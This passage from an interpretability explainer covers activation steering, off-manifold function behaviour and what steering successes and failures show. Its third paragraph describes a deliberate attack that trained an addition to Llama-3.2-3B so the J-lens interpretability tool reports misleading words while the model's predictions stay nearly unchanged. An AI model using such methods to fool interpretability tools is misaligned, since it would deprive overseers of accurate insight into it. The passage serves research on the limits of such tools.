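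They also prove something that affects how to interpret straight-line steering. Suppose the later layers compute a function f(x, y) of an activation on the unit circle. Now consider a second network that computes

g(x, y) = f(x, y) + c(x² + y² − 1)

The extra term is zero on the circle, so the two networks give the same output for every activation that ordinary inputs produce. Their outputs differ at the centre by c, which can be any number. Their responses to a small push outwards from the circle also differ, by 2c per unit of distance.

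The theorem covers smooth functions on any smooth manifold with fewer dimensions than the space around it. One can change such a function's average response to pushes perpendicular to the manifold by any linear map without changing the function on the manifold, provided the map sends to zero any direction that is tangent to the manifold almost everywhere. A model's behaviour on ordinary inputs therefore doesn't determine how it will behave when a researcher steers it through the centre of a circle.

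Mackey and colleagues exploited this freedom in Llama-3.2-3B to mislead the J-lens, a tool that uses the average response of the later layers to estimate which words an activation makes more likely. They trained a small addition to the model that moved "toaster" to first place in the tool's output for a sentence about a banana and pushed "banana" down to 83rd, while hardly changing the model's own predictions. This was a deliberate attack on one sentence. In ordinary trained models, the normal directions carried much of the tool's useful information, so responses off the manifold are evidently not arbitrary in practice.

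### What success and failure support

If an edit changes the output as predicted and a random edit of the same size does not, the later layers respond to that direction. To conclude that the model uses the direction in ordinary operation, researchers should also check that the edited activation resembles ones the model produces itself. Replacing the average activation for one count with the average for another in Haiku nearly meets this condition, while adding a vector multiplied by 100 does not. A claim about curvature needs further evidence, either from comparing edits along the curve with edits along a straight path between the same endpoints, or from finding weights whose effect depends on the curvature.

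A failed edit is harder to interpret than a successful one. The researcher may have chosen the wrong layer, as would have happened if the release-year experiment had used only layer 20, or the model may hold a second, unedited copy of the variable. On a circle, an edit along a straight path may fail because the path passes through the centre, even if the model depends completely on the circle.

A failed edit is more informative if a similar edit succeeds in the same place. In the study of object positions, edits always worked for "above" but almost always failed for "behind", at the same token and with the same method. The problem was therefore probably the direction used for "behind" or the size of the edit, not the layer or token.
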